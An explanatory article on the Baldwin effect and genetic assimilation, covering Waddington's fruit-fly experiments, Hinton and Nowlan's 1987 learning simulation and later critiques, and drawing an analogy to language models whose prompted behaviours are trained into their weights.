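# The Baldwin effect and the absorption of prompted behaviors into model weights

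## How a learned trait can become an inherited one

The Baldwin effect is an evolutionary process in which a behavior that animals once had to learn becomes innate in their descendants. Learning keeps some animals alive where others die, and over many generations natural selection favors individuals born closer to the useful behavior, until they need little or no learning. What an animal learns does not pass into its genes. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described the process in 1896, and biologists still disagree about how much it matters. Similarly, behaviors that language models first showed only under special instructions appear in later models without those instructions.

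In an early case from 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make a helpful assistant out of a language model that simply continued whatever text it received. Before every question, they put a long prompt of sample conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant, and the model continued in the same style. They then trained a model to answer the same way without the prompt. Today's chatbots behave like assistants without such examples in their prompts.

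One could say that the later model inherited what the earlier one had picked up from its prompt, or that training favored, among many possible models, one that needed no prompt. Biologists once argued over the same two explanations of how habits become instincts, and they came to reject the first for animals.

In machine learning, a network's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one use to the next. The *prompt*, or context, is the text a model receives when it is used, which shapes its behavior without changing the weights. *Scaffolding* is everything outside the weights that helps a model perform, including instructions, worked examples, tools, search and stored skills. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or its own outputs under different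 conditions. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

Biologists make a similar distinction between the *genotype*, what an organism inherits, and the *phenotype*, what the organism is and does. In the analogy, the weights are like the genotype, and the model's behavior under a given prompt is like the phenotype. *Plasticity* is how far one genotype, or one set of weights, can produce different behavior in different circumstances.

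### The proposal of 1896

Darwin thought that new habits might become hereditary if they were kept up for long enough. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on directly to their offspring what they acquired during their lifetime. In the late 1880s the German zoologist August Weismann attacked the idea with experiments and arguments, and it lost most of its support. That left a puzzle, because many instincts fit an animal's way of life so well that they look like old habits that became hereditary.

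Three people then arrived at the same solution. The historian of science Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* that the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan presented the idea to the New York Academy of Sciences in early 1896, then heard Baldwin present it at the same meeting. The paleontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn published it independently a few months later. Baldwin and Morgan had both read a posthumous book by George John Romanes that describes the mechanism in passing, which partly explains the coincidence. Baldwin called the mechanism "organic selection", and *Organic Selection* (Baldwin, 1897) gives a short statement of it that he prepared in consultation with Morgan and Osborn.

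Morgan's version begins with a sudden change in the environment. Useful inborn variations are rare and slow to appear, so a population that depends on them may die out first. A more plastic population survives because its members adjust within their own lifetimes. Their offspring do not inherit the adjustment and must make it again, but the population now has time for inborn variations in the same direction to appear, and selection keeps them when they do. Radick quotes Morgan as writing, "Modification would lead; variation follow in its wake". In a later essay, Morgan called acquired modifications the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited variations, rather than their parents.

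Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, put more weight on intelligence and imitation. One example is grasping with the thumb opposite the fingers. Suppose some creatures discover this grip under pressure, and it proves so useful that all young without it die. Only those clever or imitative enough to learn it survive. The species can then survive by learning the grip for however long an instinctive version takes to evolve. The instinct needs only a slight change in the brain's connections, since the muscles can already make the grip.

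If animals can already learn the grip, why would selection favor those born with it? Baldwin answered that imitation does not serve all the purposes a special instinct serves, so the instinct keeps some advantage. Later writers made this more precise with the concept of the *cost of learning*, the fitness an animal loses by having to learn a behavior instead of being born with it. If that cost is zero, the argument gives no reason for the behavior to become inborn.

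Baldwin did not think a learned trait would always become inherited. His paper discusses "social heredity" at length. This is the passing down of behavior by imitation and instruction, which can preserve skills that never become inborn. In humans, he thought the trend runs the other way, with instincts breaking up to make room for learning. The computer scientist Le, in *Organic Selection and Social Heredity*, argues from these passages that later accounts narrowed the idea, and that learning can steer evolution toward more plasticity when social transmission is reliable. Griffiths (2003), in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, goes further, arguing that what people now call the Baldwin effect was not central to Baldwin's theory of social heredity.

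The narrower account comes from the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who named the effect in 1953. He divided it into three steps, which may overlap in time. First, individuals acquire a useful, non-hereditary trait by interacting with their environment. Second, genetic variants arise in the population that produce a similar trait, or one with the same advantage. Third, natural selection spreads those variants, and the trait that individuals once had to acquire becomes hereditary.

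Simpson named the effect partly to play it down. He found each step plausible but doubted that the whole sequence occurred often or that anyone could prove it had. The steps might also be unrelated. If a species evolves the ability to learn a song and much later, for unrelated reasons, evolves the ability to sing it untaught, ordinary natural selection explains both changes. A distinct Baldwin effect exists only if the learning makes the inborn version more likely to evolve. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr added that the theory assumes that rigid traits are better than flexible ones, when selection may well favor flexibility.

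### Waddington's fruit flies

*Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953), published in the same issue of the journal *Evolution*, reports an experiment on whether selection can make a trait that at first appears only in response to an environmental shock appear without the shock. This process is called *genetic assimilation*.

Waddington used a wild Edinburgh strain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. All flies of this strain raised under normal conditions had a posterior crossvein, a small vein that joins two of the long veins in the wing. But when Waddington kept pupae at 40°C for four hours, 17 to 23 hours after they had formed, about a third grew into "crossveinless" adults, with a gap in the crossvein or no crossvein at all. As Waddington pointed out, the defect does not help a fly; the breeder made it an advantage by choosing which flies would reproduce.

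Waddington bred two lines of flies, and pupae in both got the heat shock in every generation. He bred the upward line only from flies that came out crossveinless, and the downward line only from flies that stayed normal. Evelyn Paton, the laboratory's technical assistant, sorted about 800 to 3,800 flies per line in each generation. The percentages below are the shares of heat-shocked flies that were crossveinless.

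| Generation | Upward line | Downward line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34% | – |
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 8 | 74% | 33% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 21 | 97% | 27% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

The two lines clearly moved apart, but selection doesn't account for all of the change. From the fifth generation on, Waddington shocked only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, because he had found that heat worked best at that age, and the response rose sharply in both lines at that point. He had no explanation for the rebound in the downward line after generation 16.

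In each generation of the upward line, Waddington also raised some pupae without heat shock. For 13 generations, all of these flies grew normal crossveins. A few crossveinless flies appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1 to 2%. Waddington bred from these and, after further selection, had four lines in which 67 to 95% of flies were crossveinless at 25°C without heat shock. At 18°C, 99 or 100% were crossveinless, which is surprising for a trait that heat had first produced. In the original Edinburgh stock and the downward line, still no flies were crossveinless at either temperature.

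Crosses between the lines showed that many genes contributed to the trait. Waddington thought most of the relevant variants had been in the wild stock from the start, each too weak to have a visible effect by itself. The stock responded to selection at once, before new mutations could have built up, and the trait would have needed many such mutations within a few generations.

If that is right, the experiment should fail in flies that have no variation to select. Bateman tested this prediction in 1959. Ordinary mixed stocks assimilated the trait, but isogenic stocks, which are so inbred that their members are genetically almost identical, did not. In the isogenic stocks, even the response to heat shock did not increase. *bric à brac (bab), a central player in the gene regulatory network*, a later study of pigmentation in flies, cites this result as the demonstration that existing variation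 matters.

Inbreeding is a matter of degree. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the procedure with a different trait, extra wing veins, in four inbred lines and a population bred from all four. The mixed population assimilated the trait from the eighth generation, and further selection without heat spread it to every fly. Of the inbred lines, one assimilated a weaker form of the trait, one never did, and two died out after three generations of heat shock. Genetic analysis suggested that the assimilation came from variants present before the experiment. New mutations may also play a part. The genetics site Genes to Genomes describes experiments by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues in which new mutations also drove assimilation.

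For comparison, Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins in flies that never had a heat shock, starting from the few that showed the trait anyway. The trait spread in these flies too, so the shock is not always necessary. It helps most when too few individuals would otherwise show the trait for selection to act on.

### A threshold model of assimilation

In the simplest explanation of these results, an all-or-nothing trait depends on a continuous underlying disposition. Each fly has some disposition to lose the crossvein, which is the sum of many small genetic and accidental influences, and the vein is missing when that disposition passes a threshold. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* models the disposition as the concentration of an activating substance. Heat shock lowers the threshold, so flies that were already near it pass it. Selection then raises the average concentration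 over generations until some flies pass the ordinary threshold without heat shock.

In an example with invented numbers, the disposition follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.5 above the population mean, and the shock reduces the disposition a fly needs by 2, so a shocked fly needs to be only 0.5 above the mean.

| | With the shock | Without the shock |
|---|---|---|
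| Before selection | 31% | 0.6% |
| After selection has raised the mean by 2 | 93% | 31% |

The shock has the same effect in both rows, and only the population has shifted. The trait almost never appeared in untreated flies before, but now it appears in nearly a third of them, and a further rise of 2 would bring that to 93%.

In the model's first generation, the breeder selects the 31% of shocked flies that show the trait. Their average disposition is 1.14 above the population mean. Offspring inherit only part of that difference. If they inherit a quarter, the mean rises by about 0.29 in one generation. The rise slows as more flies qualify as parents. Once 93% qualify, those selected are only 0.14 above the mean. On these assumptions, the mean takes about twenty generations to rise by 2. Without the shock, only six flies in every thousand would show the trait at the start.

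Waddington's real figures imply a stronger shock. In generation 16 of the upward line, 85% of flies showed the trait with heat and 1 to 2% without, which in this model implies a shock of a little over 3 standard deviations. If the shock was the same size in the original stock, where a third of the flies responded to heat, only one or two in ten thousand untreated flies would be crossveinless, which fits Waddington's finding none.

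Waddington thought selection had *canalized* the crossveinless wing, meaning that the trait had come to develop the same way whatever the circumstances. The threshold model needs no such change. Later researchers reran the experiment and found no change in the selected flies' resistance to mutations or to temperature. This suggests that, at least over a couple of dozen generations, a trait can lose its dependence on a trigger without becoming especially hard to disturb.

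### Caterpillars, and the evidence from nature

Selection on a plastic trait can lead to assimilation, but it can also increase plasticity. Biologists use the term *genetic accommodation* for both. Suzuki and Nijhout (2006), in *Evolution of a Polyphenism by Genetic Accommodation*, showed genetic accommodation in the tobacco hornworm, a large caterpillar that is normally green. They tested whether they could breed into it the color switch of a related species, which develops black at 20°C and green at 28°C.

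The researchers started from a black mutant that produces less juvenile hormone. In normal hornworms, the hormone system hides genetic differences in how color responds to temperature. Heat stress revealed those differences in the mutants, and some caterpillars turned greener than others. The Scientist reported that after ten generations of selection for a stronger color change, the caterpillars had two distinct colors depending on temperature, and their hormone levels had shifted to match.

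In a second strain, the researchers selected for caterpillars that stayed black under heat, and these lost the color change. Suzuki, Amaya and colleagues later compared the two strains in *Molecular mechanisms underlying the evolution of a color polyphenism by genetic accommodation* (2025). They found that juvenile-hormone signaling still varied with temperature in the color-changing strain but stayed low throughout in the black strain. So the same starting stock and the same stress can lead to a more flexible trait or a fixed one, depending on which response is selected for.

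Outside the laboratory, the evidence is weaker. One of the better cases is the Mexican spadefoot toad. Its tadpoles usually eat algae and detritus, but if they meet live prey early in life, some develop into a distinct carnivorous form. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals that a novel form of phenotypic plasticity evolved* describes the prevailing view that selection refined a cruder response to diet in the toad's ancestors. The carnivorous form still depends on what the tadpole eats, so even here the outcome is better plasticity, not an inborn trait. *Genomics of Developmental Plasticity in Animals* lists other candidates, including the head and mouth shapes of stickleback fish and the traits that let early four-limbed animals live on land.

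Biologists disagree about how to read this evidence. Sabarís and colleagues see ample evidence that assimilation occurs in nature but acknowledge a heated debate about how much it matters. *Evolution of Plasticity in Response to Ethanol Between Recently Separated Populations*, a fly study from January 2026, calls the evolution of adaptive plasticity through genetic accommodation sound in theory but short of empirical support. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers cannot observe the ancestors and must infer from living relatives that the plastic version of a trait came first. Even if they have the order right, that does not prove that the plastic version helped bring about the inherited one.

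The laboratory results are solid, and they show that selection can turn a triggered trait into one that appears without the trigger. But the traits were wing veins and skin color, which are not learned, so the experiments only indirectly support Baldwin's further claim that learning in particular comes first and inherited change follows.

### Telling the three processes apart

Lamarckian inheritance, genetic assimilation and the Baldwin effect can all produce descendants that show a trait without the teaching or trigger their ancestors needed to acquire it. The three processes differ in how the trait becomes inherited.

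Under Lamarckian inheritance, parents pass the acquired trait itself to their offspring. Bateman's isogenic flies that lost their crossveins to heat should therefore have had offspring more likely to lose theirs, however inbred the stock, but they did not. Waddington's downward line is a weaker test because its parents never had the trait to pass on. The upward line is a better test because its parents were all crossveinless, yet thirteen generations passed before any untreated descendant was crossveinless.

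Genetic assimilation needs variation and selection. The trigger brings out the trait in individuals already close to the threshold for it, and selection accumulates their genes. This happens whether the trigger is a lesson or the heat of an incubator, and whether or not the trait is useful to its owner.

In the Baldwin effect, learning, or another adjustment that helps the individual, changes the course of selection. Learning can keep a population alive until suitable variants arise, and it can give an advantage to individuals who are born with part of the behavior and can learn the rest. Assimilation may follow, but Baldwin held that it need not, because a population with good teachers may go on learning the behavior indefinitely.

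Unlike flies, language models can inherit acquired traits by the Lamarckian route, because developers can train the next model directly on text that an earlier one wrote under a prompt. Selection can also act on models, so it matters how much learning adds to selection. Studying wing veins can't show how much, but in 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan investigated the question with a simulated population that could learn.

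## Hinton and Nowlan's simulation and what it showed

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) set out to refute an inference that some biologists drew from the failure of Lamarckism, that learning cannot guide evolution if animals do not pass on what they learn. They wrote a program in which organisms learn and mate but pass nothing they learn to their offspring. They gave these organisms an extreme problem, which they called unrealistic, because it kept the arithmetic simple. The population solved it with learning and, they reported, never without. The paper became the standard demonstration of the Baldwin effect, although later work found a mistake in its reasoning and a gap in its evidence.

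### The rules of the model

Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and a separate gene controls each one. Of the 2^20 possible patterns of connections, a little over a million, only one is useful. A network with 19 connections right does no better than one with all 20 wrong, so a failed attempt doesn't indicate where the right pattern lies.

Every gene comes in three variants, or alleles, written 1, 0 and ?. By convention, 1 gives the connection its correct setting from birth and 0 gives it the wrong one. A ? leaves the connection to a switch that the organism can set for itself during its life. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, and Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, programmed the model again and spelled out its rules:

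1. The program creates 1,000 organisms and draws every gene at random, with probability 0.25 for a 1, 0.25 for a 0 and 0.5 for a ?. An average organism starts with five 1s, five 0s and ten ?s.
2. Each organism gets up to 1,000 guesses. In each guess it sets all its switches at random, with no memory of earlier guesses. If the whole network comes out right, it stops guessing and keeps those settings.
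3. The program gives the organism a fitness of 1 + 19(1 − g/1000), where g is the number of the guess that succeeded. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with twenty 1s has the maximum of 20.
4. The program picks two parents, with odds proportional to their fitness, and cuts both strings of genes at the same random point. The offspring gets the first parent's genes up to the cut and the second parent's genes after it. After 1,000 such matings, the offspring replace the old generation.

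Each guess lowers an organism's fitness by 0.019, which is the penalty for learning in this model. An organism that succeeds on guess 500 has a fitness of 10.5, so it can expect about half as many offspring as one born with the right settings. A parent that found the right settings for its ten learnable switches still passes on ten ?s, and offspring that inherit them have to start guessing from scratch.

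### What a partly correct genotype is worth

An organism with even one 0 cannot succeed, because learning cannot change a switch that a gene has set. The probability that a starting genotype has no 0 is 0.75^20, or about 0.003, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms can succeed. In those three, each gene is twice as likely to be a ? as a 1, so they have about 13 undecided switches on average. Thirteen switches have 8,192 combinations, and an organism making 1,000 random guesses finds the right one in about 11% of lifetimes. With ten undecided switches, there are only 1,024 combinations, and an organism succeeds about 62% of the time.

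Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, added up the chances of success for every possible number of ?s and got about one success per 1,800 starting organisms, so the chance that no organism in the first generation succeeds is 57%. Belew had estimated about two successes per generation, but his calculation gave every organism with no wrong switches ten undecided switches instead of thirteen.

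The table covers organisms whose other genes are all correct. The fitness values are Harvey's, and the other figures follow from the rules.

| Undecided switches | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness | Gain in fitness if one more switch is correct from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 | 22% |
| 13 | 11% | 2.11 | 49% |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 | 48% |
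| 8 | 98% | 15.23 | 15% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | – | 20 | – |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1, and selection could not favor any genotype over another until a perfect one turned up by luck. Learning gives a wide range of partly correct genotypes higher fitness the closer they are to the perfect one. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

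The last column shows where selection is strong. Between about 8 and 15 undecided switches, one more correct gene greatly increases how many offspring an organism has. An organism with five undecided switches needs 32 guesses on average, which gives it an expected fitness of 19.4, about 0.6 below the 20 for the inborn solution. One more correct gene would halve the number of guesses but raise fitness by only 0.3. Selection therefore strongly favors genotypes that can learn the pattern, then only weakly favors those that do not need to learn it.

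### The first fifty generations

At first, the population seems to change very little. Belew found that the few organisms that succeed mostly mate with organisms that carry 0s, so most of their offspring fail. The proportion of hopeful genotypes still rises slowly, because a successful organism gets many more matings than the rest. Eventually two successful organisms mate with each other. Their offspring have no 0s either, which makes more matings of this kind likely, and within a few generations the whole population changes. The timing of this takeoff varies a good deal from run to run, but what happens afterwards is much the same.

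The 0s are gone by about generation 20, according to Houghton's summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024). Hinton and Nowlan's graph shows that after 50 generations, about 55% of alleles are 1s and 45% are ?s. Turney calculates in *How to Shift Bias* that an average organism at that point, with eleven 1s and nine ?s, has an expected fitness of about 11.6. A population without learning would still be at about 1. By then the program had produced only 50,000 organisms, and there are over a million possible patterns.

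Hinton and Nowlan noticed that the ?s had stopped disappearing and attributed this to weak selection on the last few switches. That explanation doesn't fit their graph very well. The graph shows 45% of alleles still undecided, or nine per organism, and an organism with nine would still gain about 31% in fitness from one more correct gene. When Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations, the ?s ended at between 6% and 20% of alleles, or roughly one to four per organism, where selection is weak. Belew's version settled at about 30%. Harvey could not account for the original 45% and pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan had drawn the graph by hand, perhaps only as a rough indication.

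Weak selection only partly explains why some ?s remain. Harvey marked the genes of the first successful organism and followed them through later generations. Within about ten generations, at least half of the population's genes typically came from that one ancestor. Any ?s it carried spread along with its 1s, which geneticists call hitch-hiking. After that, the frequency of each allele rose and fell because some organisms have more offspring than others by chance. This genetic drift can outweigh a small advantage in a population of 1,000.

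The model has no mutation, so drift can also permanently eliminate the 1s at a gene. If every organism comes to carry a ? there, selection has no 1 left to favor, and that switch stays undecided. This had happened to at least one gene in 19 of Harvey's 20 runs. In those runs the ?s could never reach zero, although Belew thought they were still falling towards it very slowly.

### Whether the behavior became innate

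Fontanari and Santos drew a harsher conclusion from the same facts. They argued that the original simulation showed only the unsurprising result that selection favors the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect requires the learned behavior to become inborn, so the ?s must disappear as well as the 0s. In one of their runs with the original settings, every organism had a ? at the same one of the 20 genes by generation 91, so the population could no longer produce an organism born with the full pattern.

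They therefore ran the model until all 1,000 organisms were genetically identical, and counted how often the perfect genotype had taken over (reached fixation). They repeated this between 100,000 and 100 million times for each combination of settings. With the original settings, the perfect genotype reached fixation in 16.7% of runs. They estimated that without learning it would do so in about one run in 10 million, extrapolating from easier cases because the event was too rare to count. By this measure, learning raised the odds by a factor of almost two million.

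So the Baldwin effect does occur in the model, although Hinton and Nowlan had not shown it. The perfect genotype took over in only one run out of six, and it needed 2,026 generations on average, about a hundred times as long as the population needs to get rid of its 0s. In the other runs, the population learned the behavior quickly in every generation but never came to inherit all of it.

The odds depend heavily on how many guesses an organism gets. If it gets very few, even a nearly perfect genotype usually fails, and the population searches blindly again. If it gets very many, learning becomes so easy that the perfect genotype has hardly any advantage. Fontanari and Santos found that the best number of guesses is near 2^(0.4L), where L is the number of genes. For 20 genes that is about 256, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed.

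A lower limit helps because the fitness formula spreads the same 19 points over fewer guesses, so each guess lowers fitness by more. With a limit of 256, an organism with five undecided switches still almost always succeeds, but its 32 guesses now lower its fitness by about 2.4 points instead of 0.6. One more correct gene raises its fitness by about 7%, compared with 1.6% under the original limit.

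Evolution would not produce this best limit by itself. When Fontanari and Santos let organisms inherit different limits, between 1 and 2,000, selection favored the high ones. If two organisms succeed on the same guess, the formula gives higher fitness to the one with the higher limit. A higher limit therefore benefits the individual but works against the behavior becoming inborn.

### Incomplete assimilation when learning is cheap

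Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, infer from the model that the Baldwin effect requires learning to be a burden on the organism. Learning can make partly correct genotypes useful as long as the organism can bear the burden, but selection replaces learning with inborn settings only if the burden is large enough to matter.

Other models behave in the same way. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* describes simulated embryos whose cells can make some adjustments during development. The Baldwin effect appeared only when this ability carried a fitness penalty. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* likewise says that genetic change may not happen at all if the penalty for learning is small enough.

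Houghton's variation suggests that this has little to do with learning itself. It replaces the ?s with random groups of four organisms, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. The average number of 1s per organism rises rapidly to about 16, then slows. At 16, a group succeeds 97% of the time, so an organism gains little by having the remaining four. When Houghton gave organisms with all twenty 1s an extra breeding advantage, the average went quickly to 20. Any kind of help that makes up for missing 1s seems to produce the same stall, unless doing without the help is itself rewarded.

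The same question arises for language models. A long prompt has to be processed every time the model is used, and a developer could avoid this by training the prompted behavior into the weights.

### The mistake about mating

Hinton and Nowlan explained why their population never succeeded without learning. If an organism with a perfect genotype arose by chance, it would almost certainly mate with an ordinary one, and the mixing of genes would break up the combination. They stated that a perfect organism would on average have fewer than one perfect offspring, so the genotype would die out however often it appeared.

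The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith repeated the argument in *When learning guides evolution* (*Nature*, 1987). He considered a population of 1,000 organisms that could not learn, in which half of all alleles were correct. He argued that an organism with every allele correct would appear about once in 1,000 generations and that mating would break up the combination, so the population would in effect never evolve the right settings. Many later writers accepted this, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

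Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, checked the claim and found that it was wrong. Their calculation is short. Take a perfect organism as the first parent and a random organism as the second. If the cut falls just before the last gene, the offspring takes only that gene from the second parent, and it is perfect half the time. If the cut falls one place earlier, two genes must be right, and the chance is a quarter. The average over all 19 possible cuts is

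(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) / 19 ≈ 1/19.

A perfect organism has 20 times the fitness of the others, so it mates as the first parent about 20 times as often as an ordinary organism. These matings therefore produce an average of 20/19 perfect offspring, slightly more than one. It is also the second parent about as often, which brings the expected total to about two. A perfect genotype that appears once therefore tends to double in each generation, although chance can still eliminate it early on.

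This result depends little on cutting the genes at a single point. In a second version, the researchers let the offspring switch between parents anywhere along the string. The perfect genotype still had more than one perfect offspring on average as long as the chance of a switch between neighboring genes stayed below about 0.156, which they consider a high rate by biological standards. Hinton and Nowlan would have been right if the genes had shuffled freely.

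Learning does make mating less destructive. When an organism with no 0s mates with a random member of the starting population, the offspring only has to avoid 0s, because it can fill in the ?s by guessing. Three quarters of the partner's genes are therefore acceptable instead of half, and the same calculation gives each offspring about a 16% chance of success instead of 5%. But the difficulty for the population without learning was producing a perfect organism in the first place, and mating was never an absolute barrier.

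That difficulty varies with the starting population. Santos and colleagues used Maynard Smith's, in which correct alleles had a frequency of 50%, and the perfect genotype took over in about 17% of their runs, almost exactly the same as in the original model with learning.

| Starting alleles | Guesses | Runs in which the perfect genotype took over | Average generations when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
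| 25% 1, 25% 0, 50% ? | 1,000 | 16.7% | 2,026 |
| 25% 1, the rest useless | none | about 1 in 10 million | – |
| 50% 1, 50% 0 | none | 17.2% | 174 |

The second and third rows are both populations without learning. Learning gives an advantage of almost two million times over the second row. It gives no advantage over the third, and makes the inborn behavior take more than ten times as long to evolve. A random genotype has about a one in a million chance of being perfect if half the alleles in the population are correct, but only about one in a trillion if a quarter are.

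The second row is the better test of what learning did in Hinton and Nowlan's own population, because it removes learning without changing the supply of correct alleles. The third row counters the claim that no sexual population could solve the problem without learning. Together, the two rows suggest that learning matters most when correct alleles are scarce. Fontanari and Santos estimate that with only 10% correct alleles at the start, learning would improve the odds by 24 orders of magnitude. They found that learning lowers the odds when correct alleles are already near 50% and ?s are rare. This is probably because a genotype with one or two ?s then does almost as well as the perfect one and can take over instead.

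Hinton and Nowlan also claimed that each learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism. Santos and colleagues estimated that it takes about ten guesses to match one organism. Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 organisms, making up to 1,000 guesses each, could test about a million patterns per generation. A population of 100,000 organisms that cannot learn, starting with 50% correct alleles, did about as well and reached fixation in 28 generations on average. This comparison favors the population without learning, because it starts with twice as many correct alleles. Even at ten guesses to one organism, learning could be more efficient, since a guess takes far less time and energy than growing an organism.

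### What the assumptions exclude

The model has a single peak, with one useful pattern and all the others equally useless. This leaves out every trait that helps a little when partly developed, and most biologists think complex organs evolved through such useful intermediate stages. Where those stages exist, selection can favor each one in turn without any learning, and the advantage learning has in the model may shrink or vanish.

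Hinton and Nowlan also assumed that an organism can recognize success, since it stops guessing when its network is right. They acknowledged that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can start. The assumption excludes behaviors whose benefits the organism cannot notice, or notices too late to connect with what it did. Belew found it strange to suppose that an individual knows whether its neural wiring is correct, but thought it reasonable that an individual could tell when it had found something good.

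The target in the simulation never changes. The usual argument for learning is that some features of the environment are unpredictable, so certain decisions are best left open. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that argument but kept it separate from their own, which concerns features that stay the same for many generations. If the correct pattern changed every few generations, a gene that was correct from birth would soon become a 0, and a single 0 prevents an organism from ever matching the target. Selection would then favor keeping the ?s.

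Random guessing is a very poor kind of learning, since real learners use what happened on earlier attempts. Hinton and Nowlan argued that better learning would only strengthen their case. It would strengthen the first part of the process, in which learning gives partly correct genotypes an advantage. But it may hinder the second part, in which the behavior becomes inborn, because Fontanari and Santos's results show that learning can become too easy for that to happen. The organisms also learn alone, without Baldwin's social heredity, although Belew's paper adds a crude form of culture.

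Each gene controls one connection, and learning adjusts the same connections. Hinton and Nowlan thought the Baldwin effect would still occur if the relationship between genes and behavior were more complex, but that Lamarckian inheritance would become much harder. To write a learned behavior back into its genes, an organism would have to work out which genetic changes would produce it, by running the whole process of development and learning in reverse. This is less of an obstacle for artificial neural networks, because backpropagation, the standard training method that Hinton had helped develop a year earlier, computes how to change each weight to bring the network's output closer to a desired one.

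In the almost 40 years since, simulations have relaxed some of these assumptions. But *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most computational studies of the Baldwin effect still use simple strings of genes, populations in which any individual can mate with any other, and targets that stay fixed or change slowly.

Hinton and Nowlan did not claim to know whether real evolution faces problems like the one they simulated. They concluded that biologists who think evolution mostly has gentle slopes to climb can regard the Baldwin effect as of little interest, but those who doubt this should take it seriously. They also argued that evolution's success doesn't show that the slopes would exist without learning, because it shows only that they exist for animals as they are, many of which can learn.

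## When learning speeds up evolution and when it slows it

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each genotype is a point and the height at that point is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the landscape was flat except for one spike, and learning gave it a slope. Where a slope already exists, learning may make it steeper or flatter, and evolution is slower on a flatter slope.

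### How learning smooths a landscape

An organism that can learn tries out behaviors close to the one it was born with. Turney explains in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that its fitness is then roughly that of the best behavior it finds. A genotype near a fitness peak therefore does almost as well as one on the peak. This turns a narrow spike into a broad hill that selection can reach from farther away.

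This only works if similar behaviors come from similar genotypes. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, calls this property neighborhood correlation and constructs a case without it. Genotypes and behaviors are both strings of 0s and 1s, and behaviors with more 1s are fitter. If the genotype has an even number of 1s, the behavior is a copy of it. Otherwise, the behavior is the genotype with every digit flipped. With four digits, an organism that behaves as 0111 can learn the ideal behavior, 1111, by changing one digit. But its genotype is 1000, which is three mutations away from the genotype for 1111. The genotypes in between produce behaviors such as 1100 and 0001, which are less fit than 0111. Every generation can learn the ideal behavior, but selection can't reach the genotype that would make it inborn through a series of small improvements.

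### The hiding effect

Learning also lets individuals with poor genes catch up with those with good genes. Mayley named this the *hiding effect* in 1997 because the genetic differences remain but selection can no longer act on them.

*The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) analyzes a model by the biologist Papaj that shows how strong the effect can be. Insects must adapt to a new environment with only one kind of host plant. Each insect inherits a response to the plant, rated from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal, and learning moves it towards 1 over the insect's life. Fitness is 1 minus the square of the insect's average distance from the ideal over its lifetime. With a learning rate of 0.06 and 100 learning trials, that average is about a sixth of the distance at birth.

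Suppose two insects are born with responses of 0.2 and 0.6. Without learning, their fitnesses are 0.36 and 0.84, so the second insect has more than twice as many offspring as the first. With learning, their fitnesses are 0.982 and 0.996, and the second insect's advantage shrinks to 1.4%. Learning makes both insects much better off, but an inborn response will now take far longer to evolve.

Once everyone in a population can learn the best behavior, selection can act only on differences in what individuals lose by learning it. Mayley (1996) includes energy, time spent performing badly and harm from mistakes among these losses. Some computer simulations score individuals only after they have finished learning, which leaves most of these losses out of the score and so removes the pressure to make the behavior inborn.

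### A condition for speeding up evolution

Researchers had found in simulations that learning can either speed up or slow down evolution before they knew in general which to expect. Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, gave a condition for populations in which fitness keeps rising as the genotype changes in one direction. Greater plasticity speeds up evolution if it makes the logarithm of fitness rise more steeply with the genotype, and slows it if it makes the logarithm rise less steeply. The logarithm matters because selection depends on fitness ratios. An individual with twice the fitness of another has twice as many offspring, whether their fitnesses are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10.

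The 2009 paper expresses the condition with a *gain function*. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning and f_L(x) its fitness with learning. The gain function is

g(x) = f_L(x) / f(x).

Learning speeds up evolution if g, the factor by which learning multiplies a genotype's fitness, is larger for fitter genotypes. It slows evolution if g is smaller for fitter genotypes, and has no effect on the speed if g is the same for all genotypes.

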